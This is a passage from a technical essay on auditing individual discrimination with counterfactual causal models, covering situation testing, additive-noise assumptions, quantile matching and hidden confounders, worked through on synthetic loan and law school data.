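Here p_c and p_t are the shares of the women and of the men whom the bank refused. Alvarez and Ruggieri introduced counterfactual situation testing, which keeps the same women but uses the men whose records are most like the counterfactual record. Ordinary situation testing would compare the applicant with men who have about $80,000 and $22,000, while the counterfactual version would use men with about $95,000 and $27,700.

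Alvarez and Ruggieri measure how similar two people are by taking their difference on each numerical feature, dividing it by that feature's range in the data, and averaging the results. All features count equally, however little they matter to the decision. In the law school data, grades therefore count as much as test scores toward similarity, although test scores influence the admission decision far more.

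They flag a case when Δp exceeds a tolerance, τ, which they normally set at zero. To judge whether the difference could be chance, they calculate a one-sided interval that runs from Δp − w upwards, where

w = z · √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The case is statistically significant if the whole interval lies above τ. (The 2023 version of the paper has a minus sign between the two terms under the root, which the 2025 version corrects. With a minus, some of the published cases would require the square root of a negative number.)

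The auditor can also add the complainant to the group of women and her counterfactual to the group of men, and divide by k + 1. One published case, complainant 55, has k = 15 with both of them included, so each group has 16 members. The refusal rates are 0.81 and 0, which means 13 women out of 16 and no men. The calculation is:

w = 1.645 × √(0.8125 × 0.1875 / 16) = 0.16

0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65

This matches the lower bound in the paper. Zero is well outside the interval, so the case is significant.

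### What the tests found

Alvarez and Ruggieri generated 5,000 loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. As Alvarez and Ruggieri report in the 2023 version, the bank refused 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. It would have refused 38.7% of the same women had they been men, so the causal model accounts for essentially the whole gap. (The 2025 version gives approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but those are shares of all applicants.)

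The three tests were also applied to the law school data, with a rule that admitted only 505 of the 21,790 applicants (2.58% of white applicants and 0.94% of non-white ones). These are the cases each test flagged with k = 15, leaving the complainant and her counterfactual out of the groups. For counterfactual fairness, a case is a person whose refusal becomes an approval.

| Test | Loan data, women | Law school, non-white applicants | Law school, women |
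|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (16.8%) | 256 (7.3%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22.0%) | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) |

The first two rows differ greatly for the loan data and for race, but hardly at all for sex in the law school data, where being female barely changes an applicant's record.

The 55 loan cases in the first row appear only because the matches are approximate. An exact like-for-like comparison can never show different treatment by this bank. In those 55 cases, the women in the comparison groups had an average total of about $224,800 and the men about $227,900, and the cutoff falls between the two. Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran the tests in reverse, looking for women whom the bank had favoured. Ordinary situation testing found 45, in data that they had built to penalise women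 and never to favour them. Counterfactual situation testing found none. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as a reason to doubt the like-for-like comparison. It seems to me a reason to doubt approximate matching near a cutoff. That problem would also affect the counterfactual version, though less, because the groups it compares are usually much further apart.

In the loan data, counterfactual fairness flags more women than counterfactual situation testing. This can happen in cases like complainant 150's, where the comparison covered 16 women, including her, and 16 men, including her counterfactual. The bank refused all the women and the 15 real men most like the counterfactual, and approved only the counterfactual. This may be partly because men's salaries in these data come in steps of $10,000, so a counterfactual man on $97,000 has no close neighbours. An auditor who wants to know what would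 have happened to this woman should use the decision on the counterfactual, which she can get by entering his record into the software. The neighbours' refusals mean only that the files contain no real men whose outcomes support that decision.

The number of flagged cases also depends on k. In the loan data, counterfactual situation testing flags 288 women at k = 15, 395 at k = 100 and 534 at k = 250. A larger group includes people less similar to the complainant and is more likely to contain people on both sides of the cutoff. With τ at zero, one more refusal among the women than among the men is enough to flag a case. If k were large enough to include everybody, Δp would be the gap in refusal rates between all women and all men, regardless of the complainant. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that situation tests outside computing commonly use k = 30.

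Raising τ to 0.05 removes some of the weak cases at k = 100, where the count falls from 395 to 360. It changes nothing at k = 15, because with 15 people in each group the smallest nonzero difference is one person, or 0.067.

The woman Alvarez and Ruggieri use to introduce their method is a poor example of a reversed decision. She has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948 (the paper's introduction gives $7,048), and her counterfactual has $50,796 and $13,852. Salary plus five times balance is about $74,700 for her and $120,100 for her counterfactual, both far below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses both. According to the model, her sex lowered her salary and balance, but it did not change the bank's decision.

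### Passing one test and failing the other

A person can pass the counterfactual fairness test and still be flagged by the comparison of neighbours. Suppose a woman's total is $180,000. Her male counterpart has $223,500 and misses the cutoff by $1,500, so the bank refuses both. But the men most like him fall on both sides of the cutoff. If the bank approved six of the 15 men nearest him and none of the 15 women nearest her, Δp is 0.4 with a lower bound of 0.19, so the difference is significant. Alvarez and Ruggieri use this kind of borderline case to prove that neither test implies the other. The reverse happens when the complainant's counterpart gets a different decision but the two groups of neighbours have similar refusal rates.

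For race, the comparison of neighbours flags 25 more law school applicants than counterfactual fairness does, so some applicants must have passed one test and failed the other.

In the loan data, the cases that pass counterfactual fairness are different. When the groups include the complainant and her counterfactual, the method flags 420 women, including all 376 whose refusals would have become approvals. In the other 44 cases, the bank refused none of the men in the comparison group, so the woman's counterfactual was approved. Her own decision was the same as his, which means that all 44 women got their loans.

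Complainant 147 was just above the cutoff and got a loan. Eight of the 16 women in her group were similar to her but just below the cutoff, and the bank refused them. It refused none of the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri present cases like hers as discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. I think that is misleading for a test of individual discrimination, because a woman with a loan has no refusal to complain about. The comparison is still useful to a refused woman in her group, who needs evidence that the bank's rule works against women in her position generally.

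### What the interval leaves out

The auditor chose the neighbours for their closeness, and the software would give the same answers if they applied again, but the interval is calculated as if their decisions were random draws. A larger k narrows the interval without adding any information about the complainant. Of the 376 women whose decisions would have changed, 241 count as significant at k = 15 and 352 at k = 250, although the women, their counterfactuals and the bank's rule are the same.

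The formula also fails when everyone in a group gets the same decision. For complainant 44, the bank refused all 16 women and none of the 16 men. Both terms under the root are zero, so w is zero and the lower bound is exactly 1. This would mean there is no uncertainty, even though the sample has only 32 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that other methods exist for small samples. One of them, which combines a Wilson score interval for each group, puts the lower bound at about 0.80, which is still strong evidence and would be more believable to a judge.

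Error in the causal model is a more serious omission. The auditor first computes the counterfactual record, then treats it as fact when she looks for similar men. Suppose that women in the applicant's position lose $5,000 in salary, but the auditor's model puts the loss at $15,000. The applicant's true male counterpart would have a salary of $85,000, a balance of $24,700 and a total of $208,500, and the bank would refuse him. The auditor would instead search around a salary of $95,000 and a balance of $27,700, where she would find men with loans. She might well get a refusal rate of 1 for similar women and 0 for similar men, with an interval of zero width, even though the applicant's sex had made no difference to the decision.

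Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that using real applicants to judge whether a counterfactual is reliable may be counterproductive, because a man from a fairer world need not resemble anyone in the present one. But the men in the files are already free of the penalty that the model removes. If A has no causes and the noise terms are independent of it, women's counterfactual records should, as a group, resemble those of actual men. In the loan data they do, at least in their refusal rates of 38.7% and 39.2%. An auditor who finds a large mismatch has good reason to recheck the equations. A close match shows only that the model is right about the group, and it could still have assigned the wrong counterpart to each woman.

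## Checking whether the noise is additive, and what changes if it is not

The loan model turns a woman into her male counterpart by adding $15,000 to her salary, whoever she is. This works only if the noise is additive, which means that men's salaries have the same spread and shape as women's but are $15,000 higher, and that a woman who earns $5,000 less than the average woman would, as a man, have earned $5,000 less than the average man. An auditor can check the first claim in the bank's files, but no data could confirm or refute the second, which is about individuals rather than groups.

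### Comparing the residuals

If the noise is additive and independent of the causes, the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the causes take. Salary has only one cause in the loan model, so the auditor separates the salary residuals by sex. She should compare the two groups' standard deviations and then the shapes of their distributions, for instance by plotting each percentile of the women's residuals against the same percentile of the men's. Comparing averages doesn't help, because the regression makes both of them zero. She also plots the residuals against salary. If they spread out more as salary rises, the noise depends on salary and is not additive. A statistical test of independence can detect subtler patterns.

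Hoyer and colleagues introduced this check in 2008 to tell cause from effect when the data contain only two variables. Researchers in economics, sociology and psychology had mostly assumed straight-line effects and normally distributed noise, which *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) calls convenient but not always realistic. Without those restrictions, the residuals can help show which variable is the cause. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (Janzing and Steudel, 2009) explains that Y can sometimes be a function of X plus noise independent of X when no such equation exists from Y to X. Researchers using the method then infer that X causes Y, because if Y were the cause, the distribution of Y and the way X depends on it would have to match by an unlikely coincidence. *Causal Discovery with Continuous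 Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea to whole graphs. Its algorithm runs regressions and tests whether the residuals are independent, and the paper proves that the algorithm finds the right graph if the noise is additive and the data are unlimited.

Hoyer and colleagues assumed additive noise to find the arrows. The auditor takes the arrows as agreed and uses the same test to check whether the noise is additive. If the model fails the test, something in it is wrong, but the problem could be non-additive noise, a fitted curve of the wrong shape, a wrong arrow or a hidden common cause.

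Passing the test is weak evidence that the noise is additive if there are few applicants. The ratio of women's salary spread to men's has a standard error of about 2% with the 1,712 women and 3,288 men in the synthetic loan data, but about 14% with 50 of each.

### Two equations that fit the same data

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows how much the residuals leave open. In a fictitious randomised trial, each patient receives a dose T between 0 and 10 and has a health outcome Y. The average outcome at dose t is m(t) = 10·sin(πt/14), which rises until dose 7 and then falls. Here are two possible equations for Y, where U is standard normal noise independent of the dose:

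Y = m(T) + U

Y = m(T) + sign(5 − T)·U

In the lower equation, the noise keeps its sign at doses below 5 and changes sign at doses above 5. Because a normal distribution centred on zero is symmetric, flipping the sign doesn't alter the distribution of outcomes at any dose. The two equations therefore give the same distribution of outcomes in observational data and in every experiment. Both pass the residual check, although only the upper one has additive noise.

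The two equations imply different outcomes for individuals. Suppose Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. With additive noise, she would also have been 2.8 below average at dose 6, with an outcome of 6.9. With the sign flip, she would have been 2.8 above average, with an outcome of 12.6. Another patient had an outcome of 9 at dose 4. At dose 6, his outcome would have risen to 10.9 with additive noise but fallen to 8.6 with the sign flip, so the equations differ even on whether the higher dose would have helped him.

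De Lara adds a model in which a patient's noise at one dose is correlated with, but not identical to, their noise at another. If the noise at doses 4 and 6 has a correlation of about 0.61, Alice's outcome at dose 6 would have been around 8.0, give or take 0.8. This model also fits the same data.

An auditor who assumes additive noise has therefore chosen rank preservation, even if unintentionally. According to De Lara, such an assumption "can be nothing more than choice". The statistician Philip Dawid went further in 2000, calling untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and arguing that causal analysis should keep to the effects of interventions. But the complainant is asking about her own case, and the average effect of sex on pay doesn't answer her question.

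Some choices are still better than others. A full sign flip applied to salaries would mean that the worst-paid women would have been the best-paid men, which is implausible. Alvarez and Ruggieri defend comparing people by their rank within their own group. They argue that if a woman needs more effort than a man to reach the same salary, her rank among women is a fairer guide to which men resemble her. That is a reasonable way to pick a comparator, but a weaker way to predict what she would have earned as a man. For example, if she ranks low among women because employers penalize mothers but not fathers, she would have ranked higher among men as a father than she does among women.

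### The applicant under other salary equations

The balance equation can stay the same, with the applicant's U2 at −800. Let s be the salary she would have earned as a man. Her balance would then have been 0.3s − 800 and her total 2.5s − 4,000. The bank approves totals above $225,000, so s must be more than $91,600. Her case therefore succeeds if being a woman cost her more than $11,600 in salary. Under the additive model, the cost is $15,000, which is $3,400 more than she needs.

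In every row of this table, women earn $15,000 less than men on average:

| Assumption about salaries | Her salary as a man | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every woman loses $15,000 | $95,000 | $233,500 | Approved |
| Every woman loses 15% | $94,118 | $231,294 | Approved |
| Women's salaries vary half as much as men's, ranks preserved | $90,000 | $221,000 | Refused |
| Penalties differ, and hers is $10,500 | $90,500 | $222,250 | Refused |
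| Penalties differ, and hers is $19,500 | $99,500 | $244,750 | Approved |
| Ranks reversed | $105,000 | $258,500 | Approved |

The percentage penalty violates additivity, but the violation hardly matters in her case because her salary is close to the average. An auditor who suspects such a penalty can also model the logarithm of salary, since a 15% loss becomes a fixed subtraction on that scale.

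With unequal spread, the salary equation becomes

X1 = 100,000 − 15,000·A + (1 − 0.5·A)·U

where U averages zero. The applicant earns $5,000 less than the average woman. If women's salaries vary half as much as men's, the man at the same rank earns $10,000 less than the average man, or $90,000. The regression coefficient on A is still −15,000, so an auditor who never looked at the residuals would wrongly tell her that she had a case. She can easily avoid this mistake. The verdict changes only if women's spread is less than about 60% of men's, and a difference that large would normally be visible even with 50 men and 50 women.

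It is much harder to work out how much each person lost. Two women with identical records can both earn $80,000 even though one lost $10,500 by being a woman and the other lost $19,500. Their claims have opposite answers, but the records can't be used to tell them apart.

### Random penalties in the published data

Alvarez and Ruggieri appear to have built this problem into their synthetic loan data. Their salary equation subtracts $1,500 times a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and their balance equation subtracts $300 times a draw from a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 4. It is unclear from the printed equations whether each woman gets her own draws or all women share them.

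The results suggest that each woman's salary penalty was drawn separately. If all women shared one penalty, their salaries would come in the same $10,000 steps as men's, only lower. But in comparison groups of 15, the standard deviation of salaries is typically about $1,500 for the women and $300 to $400 for the men closest to the counterfactual. The generator is therefore almost certainly not additive, even though Alvarez and Ruggieri assume additive noise when they compute the counterfactuals.

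The example that introduces the method shows the mismatch. A woman earns $35,000, and her counterfactual salary is given as $50,796. A man's salary has to be a multiple of $10,000, and the only plausible way to reach $35,000 is to start from $50,000 and subtract ten times $1,500, so the true counterfactual is $50,000. The published figure looks like her salary plus an average gap of $15,796, estimated from the data. The error is small because her draw of 10 happened to equal the mean. For a woman whose draw was 7, adding $15,796 would overstate the counterfactual salary by about $5,300.

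The residual check would probably miss penalties like these in real data. They make women's salaries only 1.1% more variable than men's, and with 5,000 applicants that difference is about half its standard error. An auditor would need roughly 70,000 applicants for it to reach two standard errors. The $10,000 steps in the synthetic salaries reveal the penalties, but real salaries don't come in such steps.

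If the applicant's salary penalty came from the same distribution, she would get the loan as a man only if her penalty were 8 or more. Other differences between people affect salaries far more than the penalty does, so we can infer almost nothing about her own penalty from her record. Her chance of approval as a man would be about 78%, whereas under the additive model it is 100%.

De Lara expresses this kind of doubt more generally. The auditor uses the data to convert each salary into a standard score within the person's own sex. She then chooses a correlation between a woman's score and the score she would have had as a man. A correlation of 1 means rank preservation, and the published penalties imply a correlation of about 0.99. The small difference matters because salaries in the generator have a standard deviation of about $31,600, so a slight reshuffling of ranks moves people by thousands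 of dollars, and the applicant's margin is only $3,400. With normally distributed salaries and a correlation of 0.9, her chance of approval would be 61%, about the same as if she had received the salary of a man picked at random.

An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by finding out why penalties differ. If they depend on occupation or on having children, for example, she can add those variables to the model and let the effect of sex vary with them.

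### Yes-or-no features and counts

Adding a residual makes no sense for some features, such as home ownership, which can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that 60% of male applicants own a home but only 45% of female applicants do. An additive equation predicts 0.45 for the applicant. She doesn't own a home, so her residual is −0.45, and her value as a man would be 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The bank's software might still use that value and give her 15% of the points for home ownership.

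Rounding doesn't solve the problem. Every woman who doesn't own a home gets 0.15, which rounds to 0, and every woman who owns one gets 1.15, which rounds to 1. After rounding, sex would affect nobody's home ownership, although the model started from a gap of 15 percentage points.

An additive model can also produce impossible counts. If women average 2.0 late payments and men 1.4, a woman with none would have had −0.6 as a man. Test scores can have the same problem. In the law school model, a non-white applicant who scored 44 on the admission test would have scored 48.64 as a white applicant, above the test's maximum of 48. This error is mostly harmless, because a score of 48 is enough for admission with any grade average above about 2.7.

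Karvanen and colleagues treat discrete features differently. Their algorithm simulates many people and keeps those whose simulated feature matches the applicant's real one. For home ownership, suppose each person has a noise value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that women own a home if their value is below 0.45 and men if theirs is below 0.60. The applicant is a woman who does not own a home, so her value must be above 0.45. She would have owned one as a man if her value is below 0.60, which has a probability of 0.15/0.55, or 27%. This answer is sensible, but it still assumes that the people most likely to own a home as women are also the most likely to own one as men. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

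### Which findings survive

Estimating the average effects of sex on the applicants' records does not require additive noise. If the graph is right and there is no hidden confounding, the gap between men's and women's averages measures those effects, whether women lose a fixed amount, a percentage, or amounts that differ from woman to woman.

The estimate of the overall refusal rate also still holds if the noise is not additive. In the synthetic data, women would have been refused at about the men's rate of 39.2% instead of their own 60.9%, and the auditor can calculate this without matching individual women with men.

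If the noise is not additive, the auditor can no longer tell whether a particular woman's decision would have been different had she been a man. Looking at applicants similar to her predicted male counterpart doesn't help, because the model may have predicted the wrong counterpart. In general, the auditor can't determine the share of women whose decision would have changed either. The difference between the two refusal rates, about 22 percentage points, equals the share of women whom the bank refused but would have approved as men, minus the share whom it approved but would have refused as men. If being a woman never helped anyone's application, about 22% of women lost a loan because of their sex, even if the size of the penalty varied between them. If being a woman helped some applicants, more than 22% must have lost a loan because of their sex. Without any assumption about which man corresponds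 to which woman, that share could be as high as 61%.

An auditor who doubts that the noise is additive, but is confident that being female never helped any woman, can still report how many women were affected, though not which ones.

### Equations that are monotone in the noise

An auditor can relax additivity a good deal without losing the single answer for each person. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations in which, once the causes are known, each value of the noise gives a different outcome. This class includes additive noise and two common generalisations:

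V = g(causes) + U

V = l(causes) + s(causes)·U, where s is always positive

V = h(g(causes) + U), where h is invertible

In the loan case, the middle equation describes unequal spread, and the last one, with h as the exponential function, describes the 15% penalty.

They show that the data determine each person's counterfactual if the noise is independent of the causes and more noise always means a higher outcome (or always a lower one). The reasoning is short. If more noise always means a higher salary, a woman's salary rank among women is the same as the rank of her noise. The noise has the same distribution for men, so she would have had that rank among men too. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the equation. She finds the share of women who earn less than the applicant, and then the salary below which the same share of men fall:

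salary as a man = F_men⁻¹(F_women(80,000))

Here F is the share of a group earning less than a given amount, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a salary. This method, called quantile matching, gives the correct result for both unequal spread and percentage penalties, so there is little reason to assume additive noise for a feature like salary when there is enough data to estimate both distributions.

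Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out that the theorem needs more than independent noise. In the sign-flip equation from the dose trial, the noise is independent of the dose, and at any given dose each noise value gives a different outcome. But a higher noise value means a better outcome at low doses and a worse one at high doses, so matching ranks gives the wrong answer. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to extend the condition to a variable with several components, because such a variable has no single order from low to high.

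The theorem also doesn't cover penalties that differ from woman to woman. A woman's salary would then depend on two unknowns, her penalty and everything else about her, and we can't work out both from one salary figure.

### Optimal transport

Alvarez and Ruggieri mention FlipTest, a method Black and colleagues developed in 2020 that finds counterparts without a causal model. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups in the way that minimizes the total change needed to turn one group into the other. For a single continuous feature, if each change is squared before they are added up, this gives the same pairs as quantile matching.

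With several features, optimal transport pairs whole records at once. In the additive loan model, men's records are distributed like women's, but with $15,000 more salary and $5,700 more in the account. If the method minimizes total squared distance, it therefore pairs the applicant with the same man as before, who earns $95,000 and has $27,700 in the account, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether salary affects balance. If the spreads differ between men and women, the pairing can depend on how the auditor weighs a dollar of salary against a dollar of savings. The method also minimizes total change for mathematical convenience, and there is no particular reason why people's lives as the other sex would have differed as little as possible.

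### Drawing the noise again

Another response is to carry only part of a person's noise into the counterfactual. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student's predicted grade. The counterfactual keeps her ability but draws new values for passing disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour while she did her homework, so she has a range of possible counterfactual records. A predictor is fair in this sense if, among students of the same ability, its predictions have the same distribution for each sex.

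They also show how to correct an existing predictor. The method ranks a student's predicted grade among those of students of the same sex and ability, then replaces the prediction with a weighted average of the predicted grades at that rank in each group. They prove an upper limit on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the limit takes about eight times as much data. The proof assumes one already has a formula for recovering ability from the student's record.

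That is a lot to assume in the loan case, because the auditor would have to decide how much of the applicant's $95,000 is due to lasting qualities and how much to luck. If she treats all of it as lasting, she repeats the original calculation. If she treats all the noise in both equations as luck, every woman gets the same answer, a 60.8% chance of approval, which is the approval rate for men. Redrawing the noise accounts for luck better, but the more of it the auditor redraws, the less the result depends on the woman who complained.

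### Experiments on non-additive data

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, trained a neural network on artificial causal models with additive noise. Given a dataset, one individual's record and a proposed change, the network predicts that individual's outcome without being given the causal graph. They then tested how well it predicts in two simulations that break its assumptions, where they knew the right answers.

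One simulation models a factory that assembles magnetic valves. The task was to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if the machine had pressed it with a different force. At the lower of two forces, the network was wrong for about 2% of parts, while assuming that the result would have stayed the same was wrong for 6% to 7%. At the higher force, neither the network nor one of the older methods made any errors. The other simulation comes from vineyard experiments in Tuscany. For grapes harvested at a different time, the network's average error was 1.99% for sugar and 0.72% for pH, compared with 6.83% and 2.07% for assuming no change.

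These results are good, but an auditor can't conclude much from them. The factory simulation also has 104 hidden variables, so nobody can tell how much of its error comes from non-additive noise. An average error also gives little information about the errors for people near a cutoff. Accuracy varied a lot even when the noise was additive. On one artificial dataset, the network's typical error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for assuming that nothing would change.

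A more basic limitation is that there is no right answer to compare with for the loan applicant. A simulation has one because the programmer decides how an individual's noise carries over. Han and colleagues report a range of possible outcomes for each individual, but it reflects doubt about the graph and the fitted equations. They prove that with additive noise, a known graph and unlimited data, only one outcome is possible, so their range leaves out doubt about whether the applicant would have kept her rank.

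### Using several models

Karvanen and colleagues suggest testing a decision rule under several reasonable causal models, and treating unfairness under any of them as a sign that the rule is not fair in general. This suits a regulator vetting software before a bank uses it. But in a dispute over one refusal, the bank can defend itself by looking for a reasonable model in which the applicant's male counterpart is refused too, and a personal penalty of $10,500 would be enough to produce that refusal.

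More loan records won't settle that dispute, because no one can work out her personal penalty from the bank's files. Evidence about her own career might settle it. For example, if her employer hired men with similar experience into the same job in the same year, their pay would give some idea of whether being a woman cost her more than $11,600.

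## Why data cannot rule out hidden common causes

Even if the applicant could show exactly how much less she earns than comparable men, she would still have to show that her sex is the reason. Some factor missing from the bank's files might be correlated with being a woman and also lower pay. The assumption of causal sufficiency rules out such factors, but an auditor can't confirm it from the files, however many records they contain.

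### Two models that fit the same records

Here is the loan model again, next to a rival with a hidden factor H, which is either 0 or 1:

Model 1: X1 = −15,000·A + U1 and X2 = −1,200·A + 0.3·X1 + U2

Model 2: A = H, X1 = −15,000·H + U1 and X2 = −1,200·H + 0.3·X1 + U2

In Model 1, being a woman (A) lowers pay and savings. In Model 2, a hidden common cause, H, determines whether someone is a woman and also lowers her pay and savings, while A affects nothing.

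Because A always equals H, the two models produce identical records. Regressing salary on A gives a coefficient of −15,000 under both. The residuals have the same spread and shape for men and women, so the data pass every check for additive noise. Comparing women's counterfactual records with actual men's records can't distinguish the models either, because the regression makes the women's average equal the men's whatever the reason for the gap.

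The two models give different results for the applicant. Under Model 1, setting A to 0 raises her total to $233,500, and the bank approves her. Under Model 2, her salary depends on H, which is still 1, so her $80,000 and $22,000 don't change. Her total stays at $190,000, and the bank would still refuse her if she were a man.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that a hidden common cause amounts to dependence between noise terms. If the auditor leaves H out of Model 2, the noise in A is H and the noise in salary is −15,000·H + U1, so the two are dependent. She doesn't observe these noise terms, only the residuals from a regression that attributes the whole gap to A, and those residuals are independent of A.

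Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, explain that when two variables are correlated, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or a hidden factor may cause both. Researchers cannot tell which from the joint distribution. They could find out by intervening, but they cannot intervene on an applicant's sex.

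The main threat to the verdict on the applicant is a hidden cause linked to sex itself. A hidden cause of salary and balance alone would do less harm. Suppose that parental wealth raises both but is unrelated to the applicant's sex. The regression's estimate of the 0.3 coefficient is then wrong, but the error in the coefficient on A in the balance equation offsets this, so the two coefficients together still reproduce the average difference in balance between men and women. If the true model is linear with additive noise, the applicant's male counterpart is therefore unchanged.

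### What could cause a person's sex or race

For sex, hidden common causes are hard to find. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, compare birth sex in a whole population to a large randomised trial, in which chance assigns people to groups. If that is right, boys and girls start life in similar families and places, and later differences between the group averages are effects of sex. Statisticians call this property ignorability, which means that the records people would have had as men have the same distribution among actual women as among actual men. Fawkes and colleagues say that ignorability holds only approximately even for birth sex. For example, where some parents select for sons before birth, their attitudes may influence both a child's sex and education.

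So Model 2 proves that data can't rule out a hidden common cause. It isn't a serious theory of women's pay, because nobody has a plausible candidate for H at birth.

Race is different because a child's race correlates from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which later affect almost everything an auditor might measure. Fawkes and colleagues decline to assume ignorability for race in any population. Kusner and colleagues suggest treating the mother's race as protected too, but the same problem then arises a generation earlier, since her race correlates with the wealth of the family she was born into.

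Whether family wealth counts as a hidden confounder depends on what race is. If race is only ancestry, parental wealth is a separate influence correlated with it, and the auditor should remove its effect. But most social scientists regard race as a social position connected to a history of unequal resources. On that view, removing the effect of family wealth also removes part of what it means to belong to a racial group.

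Whether an auditor treats family wealth as a confounder can reverse the verdict. Take a non-white law school applicant with a grade average of 3.9 and an admission test score of 42. The applicant's weighted total is 19.14, below the cutoff of 20.8. Adding the full estimated effect of race on the test score, 4.64 points, raises the total to about 21.0, which is enough for admission. Suppose that half of those points come from differences in family wealth. An auditor who treats wealth as a confounder would add only 2.32 points, and the total of 20.07 would fall short. (Both adjusted totals ignore the small effect of race on grades.) Better data could help show how many points go with family wealth, but whether to subtract them is partly a moral question about what the school should have to correct for.

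### People missing from the files

Even if nothing causes a person's sex, something may affect who ends up in the dataset. Suppose four men earn 80, 90, 110 and 120 (in thousands of dollars) and four women earn 60, 70, 90 and 100. Every woman earns 20 less than she would have earned as a man. If all eight apply for loans, the auditor finds a gap of 20.

Now suppose that the woman earning 60 never applies, perhaps because she expects a refusal. The average for the remaining women is 86.7, and the gap falls to 13.3. The woman earning 70 would have earned 90 as a man, but the auditor's model predicts 83.3. If instead the best-paid woman had not applied, the gap would have been 26.7 and the model would have overstated every woman's loss.

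The missing woman makes the noise depend on sex. Each woman's noise term is her salary minus the average man's, with the penalty of 20 added back. For the four women, these terms are −20, −10, 10 and 20, the same as the men's. Without the first woman, they average 6.7 instead of zero, and the standard deviation of women's salaries is 12.5, compared with 15.8 for men. An auditor who noticed this difference in spread would probably conclude that the noise isn't additive, even though the difference comes from who applied.

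Fawkes and colleagues give a starker example, in which a disability halves the time a person can study each day. Anyone who has it and still earns grades good enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have been far above average without the disability. But a model with independent noise would predict that an applicant who is average among those with the disability would have been only average among those without it.

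It has been proved that such a model can give the right counterfactuals for the people in a dataset only if selection into the dataset is balanced in a particular way. In the loan case, the chance that a woman with a given record applies, relative to the average for women, would have to equal the chance she would have had as a man, relative to the average for men. This is true if the files cover everyone or are a random sample. Otherwise the influences on who applies would have to cancel exactly, and there is no obvious reason they would.

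In some datasets, an auditor can show that the condition fails. She divides the share of all women who appear in the data by the share of all men who do. If women with a particular record appear at a rate above that ratio, no model with independent noise has the right counterfactuals. For the Adult census data, the ratio is about 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in the census sample who worked at least some hours and earned more than $100, so women with such records appear at a rate of 1, far above the ratio. Valério and colleagues found with high confidence that these data show discrimination against women.

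The synthetic loan data contain 1,712 women and 3,288 men. If they came from a population with equal numbers of each, the ratio would be 0.52, and the check would expose a problem only if more than 52% of all women with a particular record had applied to this bank. Few banks attract that share of the public, so almost any bank's data would pass, however unrepresentative the women in them were. Fawkes and colleagues warn against treating a pass as evidence that the model is right.

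Selection also makes the complainant's question less clear, because she might never have applied to this bank had she been born a man. One could restrict the question to people who would have applied as either sex, but nobody can identify them. One could instead ask what would have happened had she been a man from the moment she applied. But her salary and savings are already set by then, so there is no reason to adjust them, and the bank refuses a man with the same figures.

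### Tests that catch some hidden causes

*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) surveys methods for detecting hidden causes. Every method needs an assumption beyond the data, because several hidden-variable explanations can fit the same distribution. An auditor therefore has to ask which assumptions she would accept in the loan case, and whether the method could detect the kind of hidden cause she is worried about under those assumptions.

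Running more of the usual causal discovery algorithms won't help rule out hidden common causes. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He et al., 2025) compares twelve of them, and none allows for confounding.

The best-known algorithm that allows for hidden common causes is FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which tests for independences in the data and uses them to draw a graph. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, explain that a circle at one end of a line means the data do not determine that end. FCI assumes that variables are independent only where the true causal graph requires it, and that the statistical tests give the right answers. In the loan data, each pair of variables remains dependent even after the auditor accounts for the third, so FCI connects every pair and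 puts a circle at every end. If she adds the assumption that salary cannot cause sex, the line between them gets an arrowhead at salary and keeps its circle at sex. This means that sex affects salary, or a hidden factor affects both, which she already knew before running FCI.

#### Patterns in the residuals

If the auditor assumes additive noise, she can look for hidden causes in the residuals. The hidden factor in Model 2 leaves no trace there, but a less extreme one might. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men have a trait that lowers a person's pay by $25,000 a year, and that sex itself has no effect on pay. The average gap is again $15,000. The two groups' salary distributions have the same spread but slightly different shapes, because most women have the trait and most men don't.

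If the rest of the salary noise is normal with a standard deviation of $31,600, as in the synthetic loan data, the skewness of the two groups differs by only about 0.08. That is roughly one standard error with 5,000 applicants, so the auditor would probably miss it. Even if she found it, she could not tell whether a hidden trait or a penalty that varies between women caused it.

#### Comparing several places

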